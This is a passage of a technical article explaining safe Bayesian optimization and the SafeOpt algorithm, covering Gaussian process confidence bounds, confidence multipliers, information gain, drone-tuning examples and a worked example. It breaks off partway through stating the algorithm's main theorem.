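# Safe Bayesian optimization and safe exploration with Gaussian processes: the SafeOpt method, its assumptions and how it is taught

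## Searching for good settings without trying an unsafe one

Safe Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for finding the best setting of a system by experiment when some settings would do harm and nobody knows beforehand which ones. The experimenter tries one setting at a time, measures the result, and uses all the measurements so far to choose the next. Many methods work this way, but safe Bayesian optimization also requires every setting tried to be safe, as well as the one finally chosen. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) posed the problem in this form and gave an algorithm for it, SafeOpt.

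Tuning a drone is a typical use. A simple position controller sets the drone's pitch angle based on its distance from the target and its velocity. Two numbers, called gains, set how strongly each quantity affects the command, and bad gains make the drone unstable, so that it crashes. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned these gains on a real quadrotor. In each five-second trial, the drone had to shift its position by one metre, and a score penalised tracking error, tilt and control effort. The search range held 10,000 pairs of gains between −0.6 and 0.1, deliberately including positive gains that were certain to cause crashes. The search started from (−0.4, −0.4), a pair known to fly, though poorly. A trial counted as unsafe if it performed significantly worse than this starting controller. After 30 flights,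 none of them unsafe, they had a pair with a fast, smooth response. They report that an ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have begun with (0.1, 0.1), which is an unstable controller.

An unknown function f assigns a true score to each setting in a finite set D of candidates. In round t, the experimenter picks a setting xₜ and observes yₜ = f(xₜ) + nₜ, where nₜ is random noise. The aim is to find a setting with f as large as possible while keeping f(xₜ) ≥ h in every round, where h is the safety threshold. This constraint applies to the true score, which the experimenter never sees exactly. The experimenter starts with a seed set S₀ of settings known to be safe, such as the one pair of gains above. In this basic version, f measures both how good a setting is and how safe it is.

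### Why the search needs assumptions

Sui and colleagues call the task hopeless without assumptions about f. Without a seed set, for example, there would be no basis for judging whether the first trial was safe. In his doctoral thesis, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Berkenkamp (2019) treats a safe starting point as the minimal assumption for any safe learning. That starting point can perform very poorly. If the task is to drive a car round a track quickly, standing still is good enough as a start.

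To search beyond the seed set, the experimenter needs an assumption that connects the value at one setting with the values at its neighbours. Without one, even perfect measurements of every seed setting are consistent with two functions, one above h at any given new setting x and the other below it. The experimenter cannot tell from the measurements which function is correct, so a careful experimenter would never leave the seed set.

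The simplest such assumption is a speed limit. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for every pair of inputs, where d is a distance. Say that h = 0, that L = 2, and that a seed setting has the value 1.0. Within a distance of 0.5 the function can fall by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1, so every setting in that range is safe. The experimenter can now measure there and extend the safe range again from the new points. In general a safe input x′ certifies x whenever f(x′) − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h. A seed that sits exactly at the threshold has no margin to spend and certifies only itself. Berkenkamp and colleagues met the same limit with the drone: they could not set the threshold equal to the starting controller's own score, because the search would then have had nowhere to go.

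Because safe methods can only step outward like this, they can't reach the best safe setting if it lies beyond a strip of unsafe ones too wide for a certified step. The realistic goal is the reachable optimum, the best input that certified steps can reach from the seed set.

### Gaussian process regression

When measurements are noisy, the experimenter knows only a range in which f(x′) probably lies. SafeOpt gets these ranges from a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A mean function and a kernel fully specify a GP. The mean is usually zero before any data arrive. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the values at x and x′, so it expresses how similar those values should be. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²), in which the lengthscale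 ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still have similar values.

Suppose n measurements y = (y₁, …, yₙ) have come in, with normal noise of variance σ². The prediction at any input x is then a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

μₙ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K is the n × n table of kernel values between the measured inputs, k(x) is the column of kernel values between x and each measured input, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is its prior value minus the reduction due to the data. Since y does not appear in the second formula, the uncertainty for a fixed kernel and noise level depends on where the experimenter measured and not on the results.

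Two measurements are enough to see this at work. Take ℓ = 1 and σ² = 0.01, with a reading of 1.0 at x = 0 and a reading of 0.5 at x = 1. The kernel value between the two inputs is exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.607, so K + σ²I has 1.01 on its diagonal and 0.607 off it. Multiplying its inverse by the readings gives the weights 1.084 and −0.156. At x = 0.5 both kernel values are 0.882, and the mean is 0.882 × (1.084 − 0.156) ≈ 0.82. The same arithmetic for two more distant inputs gives:

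| Input x | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean − 2 s.d. | Mean + 2 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.74 | −1.44 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 2.00 |

The prediction has little uncertainty between the two measurements. At x = 4, the data don't noticeably change the prior. If the threshold is h = 0, only x = 0.5 has its whole interval on the safe side.

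The factor of 2 in the table is a convenient choice that Berkenkamp and colleagues also used for the drone. A real guarantee needs a multiplier backed by a proof, which in turn needs an assumption about f. The GP describes a random function, but the drone's true score is a fixed one, so Sui and colleagues assume that f has a bounded RKHS norm. This norm is a single number that measures how large and how rough a function is relative to the kernel. Functions that vary sharply within a lengthscale have larger norms than those that vary gently. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, had already used a bound of this kind to analyse a search with no safety rule.

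### Why ordinary Bayesian optimization tries unsafe settings

Bayesian optimization is a search for the maximum of a costly unknown function in which a probabilistic model, usually a GP, determines each next trial. The search has to balance two needs: measuring where the predicted value is high, and measuring where the uncertainty is so large that something better might be hiding. Srinivas and colleagues analysed a rule that settles the balance in one line, GP-UCB (the letters stand for upper confidence bound):

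xₜ = the input that maximises μₜ₋₁(x) + β · σₜ₋₁(x)

where β is the confidence multiplier. The rule selects the input with the highest plausible value. If that value turns out to be real, the search has gained a good setting; if not, the measurement lowers the upper bound there and the search moves on. Srinivas and colleagues proved that under their assumptions the average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero for several common kernels. Their standard of success is the total reward over the run, so a few terrible trials early on cost very little.

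A safety rule does not allow that trade-off. Of the three inputs in the table, GP-UCB with β = 2 picks x = 4, which has the highest upper bound, 2.00. The predicted value there is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so under the model the chance of falling below h = 0 is about one half. The problem extends beyond this example because uncertainty is greatest far from the data, where the experimenter has no evidence of safety. The drone's hypothetical first trial at (0.1, 0.1), for instance, is at the corner of the search range farthest from the starting gains, about 14 lengthscales away.

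Sui and colleagues compared GP-UCB with SafeOpt on stored data. In one test, the settings were films, a user's recorded ratings served as f, and the threshold was the average of all ratings. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, GP-UCB's fourth choice was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold. SafeOpt's first four choices all met the threshold. Another test used muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries, recorded over 351 electrical stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. A bad configuration can cause pain and set back recovery. GP-UCB again chose settings below the threshold early on, while SafeOpt very rarely did. Both tests used past measurements rather than live animals or patients, but they are enough to show how the rule behaves.

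Sui and colleagues also tested an obvious fix, which is to apply the GP-UCB rule only to settings that the model already certifies as safe. This kept to the threshold about as well as SafeOpt but found worse settings on average, because it sometimes skipped low-scoring points at the edge of the safe region whose measurement would have expanded that region.

### What the promise covers

SafeOpt guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ for a δ that the user chooses, no trial in the entire run violates the threshold. This is stricter than allowing each trial a separate chance δ of failure. With a 5 percent chance of failure per trial, a run of 30 independent trials would avoid a violation only about 21 percent of the time.

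Much work on optimization under constraints offers a weaker guarantee than this. One kind requires only that the final answer satisfy the constraint. Berkenkamp's example is a 2014 method by Gelbart and colleagues, which may evaluate unsafe settings while it searches. That is reasonable when a violation means a useless result. In their survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) reserve the term "feasibility constraint" for such cases and "safety constraint" for those in which a violation breaks the equipment or kills someone.

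Another kind of constraint limits an average. Berkenkamp warns that a system can satisfy a constraint in expectation and still violate it often. Suppose a drone passes an obstacle with a margin of +1 on nine flights out of ten and hits it on the tenth, which counts as −1. The average margin is 0.8, so the drone satisfies a constraint that only requires the average to be positive.

A third approach, as Kim and colleagues formulate it, lets the algorithm evaluate a fixed number of unsafe inputs, after which it has failed and must stop. A high limit makes sense if an unsafe input only crashes a computer simulation. SafeOpt is the strict case, where the limit is zero, although its guarantee still allows a probability of up to δ that the run evaluates an unsafe input.

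Berkenkamp's thesis distinguishes two ways a learning system can do harm, and even the strict guarantee covers only one of them. In the first, the engineer can say what counts as safe but does not know the environment, and so cannot tell in advance which actions will be safe. In the second, the objective is missing or wrong, and the harm would occur even with a perfect model of the environment. His methods address only the first, as does SafeOpt, because its guarantee applies to whatever f and h the user wrote down.

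This went wrong in one of Berkenkamp's own experiments. He was tuning a different drone controller and used the tracking error to measure both performance and safety. This measure favors aggressive flying, so the algorithm came to classify very aggressive settings as safe. These settings amplified sensor noise, and the run ended in a serious crash. He then added a separate limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's angular velocity, and the search stayed within its constraints. The algorithm could not have supplied this limit itself, because the tracking error gave no indication that it was needed.

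### Where the problem came from

SafeOpt had several forerunners. Level-set estimation maps where an unknown function crosses a given value, and Gotovos, who also co-wrote the SafeOpt paper, published an algorithm for this in 2013. The mathematics is similar, but level-set methods take measurements on both sides of that value, whereas SafeOpt must avoid the unsafe side. Safe active learning also avoids unsafe points, but it aims to learn a function accurately over the safe region rather than maximise it. Schreiter (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used a GP classifier to separate safe regions from unsafe ones, derived an upper bound on the probability of failure, and tested the method on keeping an inverted pendulum upright.

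Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, had earlier studied a more ambitious version of the problem, in which each action moves the system into a new state with probabilities that the learner does not fully know. Most exploration methods for such systems assume that every state can be reached from every other, so any mistake can eventually be undone. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore called a plan safe if, whenever the experiment is cut short, the system can still return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. They proved that deciding whether such a plan exists is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known, so they used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Sui and colleagues studied a narrower problem, in which earlier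 trials do not affect the state in which the next one starts, as with the five-second flights. This allowed a much simpler algorithm and a proof that it comes close to the reachable optimum. Moldovan and Abbeel's method has no guarantee of this kind.

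## Turning a Gaussian process into a bound that holds everywhere

In every round, SafeOpt uses lower limits on f at many inputs to decide where it may go next, and a single limit that is too high can lead to an unsafe trial. The limits therefore have to be correct all at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence multiplier β must satisfy

|f(x) − μₜ₋₁(x)| ≤ β · σₜ₋₁(x) for every input x in D and every round t.

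This is a uniform bound. The usual "mean plus or minus two standard deviations" gives a much weaker guarantee. It contains a normal variable about 95.4 percent of the time at a single input picked in advance. The quadrotor search had 10,000 candidate pairs of gains, so even if the GP described the score perfectly, an average of about 455 true scores would lie outside the band in any given round, half of them below it. These misses would cluster because neighbouring scores are similar. Many runs would have none, and a few would have large patches of unsafe settings that look safe.

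### Two readings of the probability

In the Bayesian reading, f itself is random: it is a draw from the GP whose kernel the user chose. Srinivas and colleagues proved a uniform bound for this case in a few lines. Given the data, f(x) is normal with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), so it lies more than c standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−c²/2). Adding this up over all the inputs gives a failure chance of at most |D| · exp(−c²/2) per round, where |D| is the number of candidates. Srinivas and colleagues then allow round t a failure chance of 6δ/(π²t²), because these allowances add up to δ over all rounds. Solving for c gives the multiplier

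√(2 log(|D| π² t² / 6δ)),

with natural logarithms here and below. For 10,000 candidates and δ = 0.01 it is 5.35 in round 1 and 6.50 in round 30, so the honest band is about three times as wide as the customary one. A continuous range of inputs needs an extra condition, that draws from the GP rarely have very steep slopes. The squared exponential kernel meets it. So do the smoother members of the Matérn family, a group of kernels with a parameter ν that sets how smooth the functions are (smaller ν means rougher).

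In the frequentist reading, f is one fixed function with RKHS norm at most B, and only the measurement noise is random. A 99 percent guarantee then means that if the experimenter repeated the whole run on the same drone with fresh noise, the intervals would hold throughout in at least 99 percent of repetitions. In the Bayesian reading, the intervals hold for 99 percent of drones whose scores are draws from the GP, so they could still fail nearly always on the one drone the experimenter has. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that SafeOpt's problem is frequentist. Sui and colleagues describe f as a sample from a GP when they set up the model, but they prove their safety guarantee for a fixed f with bounded norm and use the GP only for the formulas for the mean and the standard deviation.

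Neither the Bayesian nor the frequentist reading contains the other. For a sum of kernel bumps, f = Σ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ), the squared norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), so a single bump of height 1 has norm 1 under the squared exponential kernel. Draws from a GP are much rougher, and Srinivas and colleagues note that over a continuous range their norm is infinite with probability one. On a grid of n candidates the norm is finite, but its square averages n, so the norm is about 100 for the drone's grid. A function that is typical under the Bayesian reading can therefore have a norm far above a frequentist limit of B = 1 or B = 10.

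### Three multipliers

SafeOpt's guarantee and the later improvements on it all use the frequentist reading. Sui and colleagues took their multiplier from Srinivas and colleagues. It is √βₜ, where

βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ).

Here γₜ is the information gain, the most information that t measurements can provide about f under the GP model. In this formula, B is an upper bound on the squared norm. The noise must have mean zero given the past and must never exceed a known limit, which rules out normally distributed noise.

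Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a smaller one:

βₜ = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + log(1/δ))).

This βₜ multiplies the standard deviation directly, and B now bounds the norm itself. The noise must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. This includes normal noise and any zero-mean noise that stays within ±R.

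The third multiplier replaces γ with a quantity that the user can compute from the inputs measured so far:

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) √(log det(I + K/λ) + 2 log(1/δ)).

K is the kernel table from the GP formulas, det is the determinant, and λ is the noise variance the user enters into those formulas (σ² in the earlier section). Fiedler and colleagues derived this form from Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis. They note that it improves on the 2017 result even though it is older, and that machine learning researchers have rarely used it.

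With B = 1, γ = 5, t = 10, δ = 0.01 and R = 1, the 2010 multiplier is about 125 times the 2017 one. Here t/δ is 1,000, its logarithm is 6.91, and the cube of that is about 330. The 2010 formula therefore gives βₜ = 2 + 300 × 5 × 330 ≈ 494,000, and the multiplier is √βₜ ≈ 703. Chowdhury and Gopalan's 2017 formula gives 1 + √(2 × (5 + 1 + 4.61)) ≈ 5.6. The determinant form gives about 5.4 at λ = 1 if the measured inputs are the most informative possible. If they carry only 2 units of information instead of 5, it gives 4.6.

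Suppose an experimenter measures one setting repeatedly, with an assumed noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 1, until its interval is no wider than ±1. After n readings the posterior variance is 1/(1 + n), so a multiplier of 703 requires about 494,000 readings, while a multiplier of 5.6 requires a little over 30. Both counts are underestimates because they hold γ and t at the values above, and both grow during a run. No experiment on a real machine could use the 2010 formula as it stands. People who implement SafeOpt generally replace it with a small constant, so the proof no longer applies.

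### Information gain

The information gain from a set of measured inputs is ½ log det(I + K/λ). This equals a sum over the measurements, in which a reading at an input whose variance was σ² just beforehand adds ½ log(1 + σ²/λ). Repeating a measurement therefore adds much less than measuring where the uncertainty is still high. In the two-measurement example of the previous section, with λ = 0.01, the reading at x = 0 contributes 2.31 and the one at x = 1 contributes a further 2.08. A second reading at x = 0 instead would have contributed only 0.34.

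γₜ is the largest value that any set of t inputs can reach. Finding that set exactly is NP-hard, but there is a simple way to get an upper limit. Srinivas and colleagues show that always measuring the most uncertain input gathers at least 63 percent of the maximum, so dividing the result by 0.63 gives a number that γₜ cannot exceed. The user can work this out before the first trial, because GP variances do not depend on the readings.

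How fast γ grows depends on the kernel and on the number of input dimensions d. For the squared exponential kernel, it grows at most like (log T)^(d+1) over T trials. For Matérn kernels, Srinivas and colleagues gave a rate of T^(d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+1))), up to a logarithmic factor. Vakili and colleagues (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, lowered this to T^(d/(2ν+d)), again up to logarithms, and showed that it cannot be lowered further except in the logarithmic factors. For ν = 2.5, a common choice, the rates are:

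| Input dimensions | Rate of Srinivas and colleagues | Rate of Vakili and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.29 | T^0.17 |
| 2 | T^0.55 | T^0.29 |
| 5 | T^0.86 | T^0.50 |
| 10 | T^0.96 | T^0.67 |

Chowdhury and Gopalan prove that the standard deviations at the inputs tried add up to at most √(4(T + 2)γ), so their average shrinks roughly like √(γ/T). The multiplier grows like √γ. An interval's width is the product of the two, about γ/√T, so the theory guarantees that the width shrinks only if γ grows more slowly than √T, that is, with an exponent below one half. For ν = 2.5, the older rate met this condition only in one dimension, while the newer rate meets it in up to four. The same condition had been a problem for GP-UCB. According to *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023), Chowdhury and Gopalan's analysis still left some kernels without a proof that the average shortfall vanishes.

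The squared exponential rate grows slowly by comparison only when T is very large. Between 100 and 10,000 trials log T doubles, so (log T)^(d+1) grows 8-fold in two dimensions and 2,048-fold in ten. The true γ can grow at most 100-fold over that range, because a hundred times as many measurements can provide at most a hundred times as much information. In ten dimensions the formula has no practical use at these run lengths, and a user would do better to compute the limit numerically or use the determinant form.

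### Why the information gain appears

Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof explains both γ and the determinant. Take R = 1 and λ = 1, and let ε be the column of noise values so far. The error at an input x has two parts. One part would remain even with perfect readings, because the GP mean smooths f and interpolates between measurements. The norm limit keeps this part below B · σ(x). The other part is the noise that enters the mean through the readings, and it is at most

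σ(x) · √(εᵀ K (K + I)⁻¹ ε).

Both limits depend on the input x only through σ(x), so a limit on the square root covers every input at once. There is no need to add up failure probabilities over a grid, which is why |D| does not appear in the frequentist multipliers.

It remains to limit the quantity under the root in every round. The difficulty is that K depends on where the search measured, and the search chose those places on the basis of earlier noisy readings, so standard results for independent sums do not apply. The way round this is to imagine a gambler who bets on the noise. Fix any function g, and let the gambler's fortune after t rounds be

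Mₜ = exp(Σ εₛ g(xₛ) − ½ Σ g(xₛ)²),

where the sums run over the rounds so far. Because the noise is sub-Gaussian, each round multiplies the fortune by at most 1 on average, no matter how the past determined xₛ. The expected fortune therefore never exceeds its starting value of 1. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.

A single g is not enough, since nobody can know in advance which bets would best expose a run of bad noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan therefore average the fortune over all functions g drawn from a GP with kernel k. The average has a closed form,

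exp(½ εᵀ K (K + I)⁻¹ ε) / √det(I + K),

and its expectation is still at most 1. A non-negative quantity with expectation at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

εᵀ K (K + I)⁻¹ ε ≤ log det(I + K) + 2 log(1/δ).

The proof covers all rounds together by applying the argument at the first round in which the limit fails, if there is one. The resulting inequality is called self-normalized because the matrix that scales the noise comes from the same run as the noise. γ enters the multiplier as an upper bound on the information gain of the measured inputs, which is half of log det(I + K). Informally, this is because noise can distort the estimate in as many independent directions as the measurements can distinguish, and the interval has to allow for all of them. For a function that is linear in d inputs, γ grows like d log T, so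 it is roughly a count of the unknown coefficients.

The GP in the averaging step is only a proof device, and f stays fixed throughout. The 2010 proof instead used an inequality for martingales with bounded steps and an induction over rounds, which led to the factor of 300, the cubed logarithm and the requirement of bounded noise.

### The multiplier and the standard deviation belong together

Comparing multipliers alone can mislead, because the standard deviation depends on the noise variance λ that the user enters. The two-measurement example shows how much. Suppose the noise really has R = 0.1, with B = 1 and δ = 0.01. The determinant form is valid for any λ, and for the input x = 0, where the experimenter read 1.0, it gives:

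| Assumed noise variance λ | Multiplier | Mean | Standard deviation | Interval for f(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.24 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.47 to 1.51 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 0.53 | 0.67 | −0.35 to 1.42 |

The row with the smaller multiplier has the wider interval. With a threshold of h = 0, the setting passes in the first row and fails in the second, although both rows use the same data and both intervals are valid.

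Combining the standard deviation from one row with the multiplier from another can give an interval that is too narrow. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem sets λ = 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of rounds, regardless of the actual noise. The 2/T is needed because K has no inverse when the search measures one input twice, and it also produces the "+ 1" under the root. Their multiplier for this example is about 1.35. A user who computes the standard deviation with the realistic value λ = 0.01 and then applies 1.35 gets an interval of ±0.13, which the theorem does not support. The determinant form at that λ requires ±0.52. Several earlier results had tied λ to the true noise variance, and *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) extended the self-normalized approach to the case where they differ.

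In this example too, a valid interval makes safety harder to show. At x = 0.5, the lower limit was 0.44 with two standard deviations. With the multiplier of 5.24, it is −0.18, so the same data no longer show that x = 0.5 is safe.

### Tighter bounds since 2025

All three frequentist multipliers scale a single standard deviation, which lumps together uncertainty from missing measurements and uncertainty from noise. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, separate them. The GP mean at x gives the readings the weights h(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x), so the noise enters it with the same weights, on a scale of R times the length ‖h(x)‖ of the weight vector. Their half-width is

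B √(σ²(x) − λ‖h(x)‖²) + c · R‖h(x)‖,

plus a correction for inputs between grid points. The factor c is √(2 log(4πₜZ/δ)), where Z is the number of grid points and πₜ = π²t²/6 spreads the failure chance over the rounds. The norm bound B now multiplies only the part of the error that has nothing to do with noise, and γ has gone. In exchange the number of grid points is back, as in the Bayesian bound, though only inside a logarithm.

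For x = 0.5 in the running example, with 10,000 candidates and λ = 0.01, the first term is 0.17 and the second is 0.45. The half-width is 0.63, compared with 1.00 for the determinant form. The lower limit therefore rises from −0.18 to 0.19, and x = 0.5 counts as safe again. Teutsch and colleagues report clear improvements over earlier bounds in their numerical tests, including tests of safe control.

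It isn't obvious that this narrower interval carries over to an adaptive search such as SafeOpt without a further step. The theorem places no explicit condition on how the experimenter chose the inputs, but its proof assumes independent noise and starts from concentration inequalities for the weighted noise at each input and round separately. Such inequalities normally treat the weights as fixed. In a sequential search the weights depend on earlier noise, because earlier readings determined where to measure next, and the gambler's argument was built to handle this dependence. The problem does not arise for data collected according to a fixed plan.

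The same paper also covers noise with heavier tails. If the user knows only the variance of the noise, the factor c in this example rises from 5.8 under the sub-Gaussian assumption to about 3,600. Certification is then hopeless in practice, for the same reason as with the 2010 multiplier.

Two other recent results change how noise is treated, although neither is about safety. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) contains a self-normalized inequality of the Bernstein type that uses the variance of the noise and does not depend on the dimension of the function space. It rests on an extension of the martingale inequality behind the 2010 proof, in which the limit on the accumulated variance may depend on the data. Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025) consider readings that are wrong because of a failed sensor or a contaminated sample. They prove that a single large enough outlier can move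 the ordinary GP mean arbitrarily far from f, and no multiplier computed from the formulas above accounts for that. They reduce the weight of readings far from a reference value and widen the interval by an amount that grows with the number of corrupted readings. The user has to specify an upper bound on that number in advance.

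## The SafeOpt algorithm step by step

A valid multiplier gives every candidate setting an interval that contains its true score. SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, uses these intervals to choose the next trial. Before the search begins, the user supplies the finite set D of candidates, a GP prior, a Lipschitz constant L for a distance d, the seed set S₀ and the threshold h. The algorithm then repeats the same round until the user stops it.

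### One round

Each round starts from the GP fitted to all earlier readings. At every input x, the GP gives the interval

Qₜ(x) = μₜ₋₁(x) ± √βₜ · σₜ₋₁(x),

where √βₜ is the confidence multiplier in the notation of the 2015 paper. SafeOpt intersects this interval with the ones from all earlier rounds:

Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ Qₜ(x).

The interval Cₜ(x) has lower end lₜ(x), upper end uₜ(x) and width wₜ(x). At the start, C₀(x) runs from h to infinity if x is a seed, because the user already knows that seeds are safe. For every other input, C₀(x) is the whole real line.

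SafeOpt intersects the intervals because a new reading can move a GP interval in either direction. A poor reading lowers the mean and may bring the lower limit down with it. With the intersection, lower limits can only rise and upper limits can only fall, so an input that SafeOpt has certified stays certified. If every interval contains f(x), so does their intersection. If the intersection is empty, at least one interval was wrong. The drawback is that later readings cannot bring down a lower limit that was too high.

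SafeOpt next updates the safe set:

Sₜ = all x′ in D such that lₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in Sₜ₋₁.

This is the Lipschitz rule from the first section, with the lower limit in place of the true value. In round 1 the lower limit at each seed is exactly h, so the rule adds no new points. S₁ therefore equals S₀, and the first trial is always at a seed.

Some safe inputs are worth measuring because the result might extend the safe set. These are the expanders:

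Gₜ = all x in Sₜ such that uₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ in D outside Sₜ.

The test is the same as for the safe set, but with the upper limit. It asks whether x would certify anything new if its true score were as high as the interval allows. Other safe inputs are worth measuring because they might be the best. The potential maximizers are

Mₜ = all x in Sₜ such that uₜ(x) ≥ the largest lower limit anywhere in Sₜ.

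An input drops out of Mₜ once its most hopeful value is below what some other safe input is sure to reach.

SafeOpt then measures the input in Gₜ ∪ Mₜ with the widest interval, adds the reading to the GP, and begins the next round. If the user stops, the recommended setting (x̂ₜ in Sui and colleagues' notation) is the safe input with the highest lower limit.

The selection rule has no explicit term for balancing expansion against optimization. With common kernels, the widest intervals lie at the edge of the safe set, so early trials mostly expand it. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, describe three rough phases in the 30 drone flights. The first few flights stayed close to the starting gains, later ones sampled more coarsely to expand the safe region, and the last ones refined the best gains on a finer scale. They also explain why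 SafeOpt does not measure the most uncertain input in the whole safe set. Doing so would use trials to learn the function at inputs that can neither enlarge the safe set nor be the optimum.

### A worked example

Suppose the inputs are the grid 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, with h = 0, L = 5 and a single seed at 0.5, and that after some readings the confidence interval at 0.5 is [1.0, 1.6]. The lower limit guarantees safety within a distance of 1.0 / 5 = 0.2, so SafeOpt certifies 0.3 to 0.7. The nearest uncertified inputs, 0.2 and 0.8, are 0.3 away from the seed. Since 1.6 − 5 × 0.3 = 0.1 is positive, another measurement at 0.5 might raise the lower limit enough to certify them, which makes 0.5 an expander.

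Suppose more readings at 0.5 produce the GP interval [1.5, 1.9]. Its overlap with the old interval is [1.5, 1.6]. The lower limit now certifies inputs up to 0.3 away, so the safe set grows to include 0.2 and 0.8. The nearest uncertified inputs are then 0.4 away, and 1.6 − 5 × 0.4 = −0.4, so 0.5 is no longer an expander and further progress has to come from other inputs.

Suppose that, a little later, the highest lower limit of any interval in the safe set is 1.5. A potential maximizer then needs an upper limit of at least 1.5.

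| Input | Interval | Upper limit − 5 × distance to nearest uncertified input | Expander | Potential maximizer | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | [0.1, 2.2] | 1.7 | yes | yes | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | [0.4, 2.0] | 1.0 | yes | yes | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | [1.1, 1.8] | 0.3 | yes | yes | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | [1.5, 1.6] | −0.4 | no | yes | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | [1.0, 1.4] | −0.1 | no | no | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | [0.3, 1.3] | 0.3 | yes | no | 1.0 |
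| 0.8 | [−1.0, 1.4] | 0.9 | yes | no | 2.4 |

SafeOpt measures 0.8 because it has the widest interval, even though it cannot be the best setting. A GP-UCB rule restricted to safe inputs would measure 0.2, which has the highest upper limit. It would not choose 0.8 as long as another safe input had an upper limit above 1.4, so it might never explore the inputs to the right of 0.8. The input 0.6 is also safe, but SafeOpt does not currently consider it for measurement.

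The GP interval at 0.8 extends down to −1.0, well below the threshold. SafeOpt may still try 0.8, because the score at 0.5 is at least 1.5 and can fall by at most 1.5 between the two points. SafeOpt does not use the GP interval at 0.8 in deciding that 0.8 is safe.

### The reachable optimum

To judge how well the algorithm does, Sui and colleagues ask what any algorithm could achieve by certified steps if it could learn f only to within some accuracy ε. Repeated noisy readings never give f(x) exactly, so ε has to be greater than zero. They define the one-step reachability operator, which takes a set S of safe inputs and returns

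The set R_ε(S) consists of S and every x in D such that f(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S.

Applying the operator over and over to the seed set gives a growing sequence of sets. Because D is finite, the sequence eventually stops growing, and the set where it stops is R̄_ε(S₀). The reachable optimum is the highest score in it:

f*_ε = the maximum of f(x) over x in R̄_ε(S₀).

The operator uses the true f, so nobody can compute R̄_ε(S₀) during a search. It serves only as a benchmark.

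Let the true scores in the example be:

| Input x | True score f(x) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 |
| 0.3 | 1.90 |
| 0.4 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 (seed) | 1.55 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 |

With ε = 0, the seed reaches 0.2 to 0.8 in one step, and 0.2 then reaches 0.1 and 0. Expansion to the right stops at 0.8 because a step to the next grid point needs a margin of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the score at 0.8 is 0.4. No input further left has enough margin to reach 0.9 either. The reachable set therefore contains the nine inputs from 0 to 0.8, and the reachable optimum is 1.90 at x = 0.3. Both 0.9 and 1.0 are safe, but no certified step leads to them. The reachable set is the same with ε = 0.1.

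The grid spacing affects this result. With points every 0.05, a step needs a margin of only 0.25, and the search could continue past 0.8 if the scores in between stay near 0.4. But a finer grid has more points to certify, and the theorem's bound on the length of the search depends on the number of reachable points.

### Theorem 1

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, and its squared RKHS norm is at most B.
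- The noise has mean zero given the past and never exceeds a known limit.
- The seed set is not empty, and every seed has f(x) ≥ h.
- βₜ follows the 2015 formula from the previous section.

For any ε > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, let t* be the smallest positive whole number that satisfies

t* / (β γ) ≥ C₁ (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε²,

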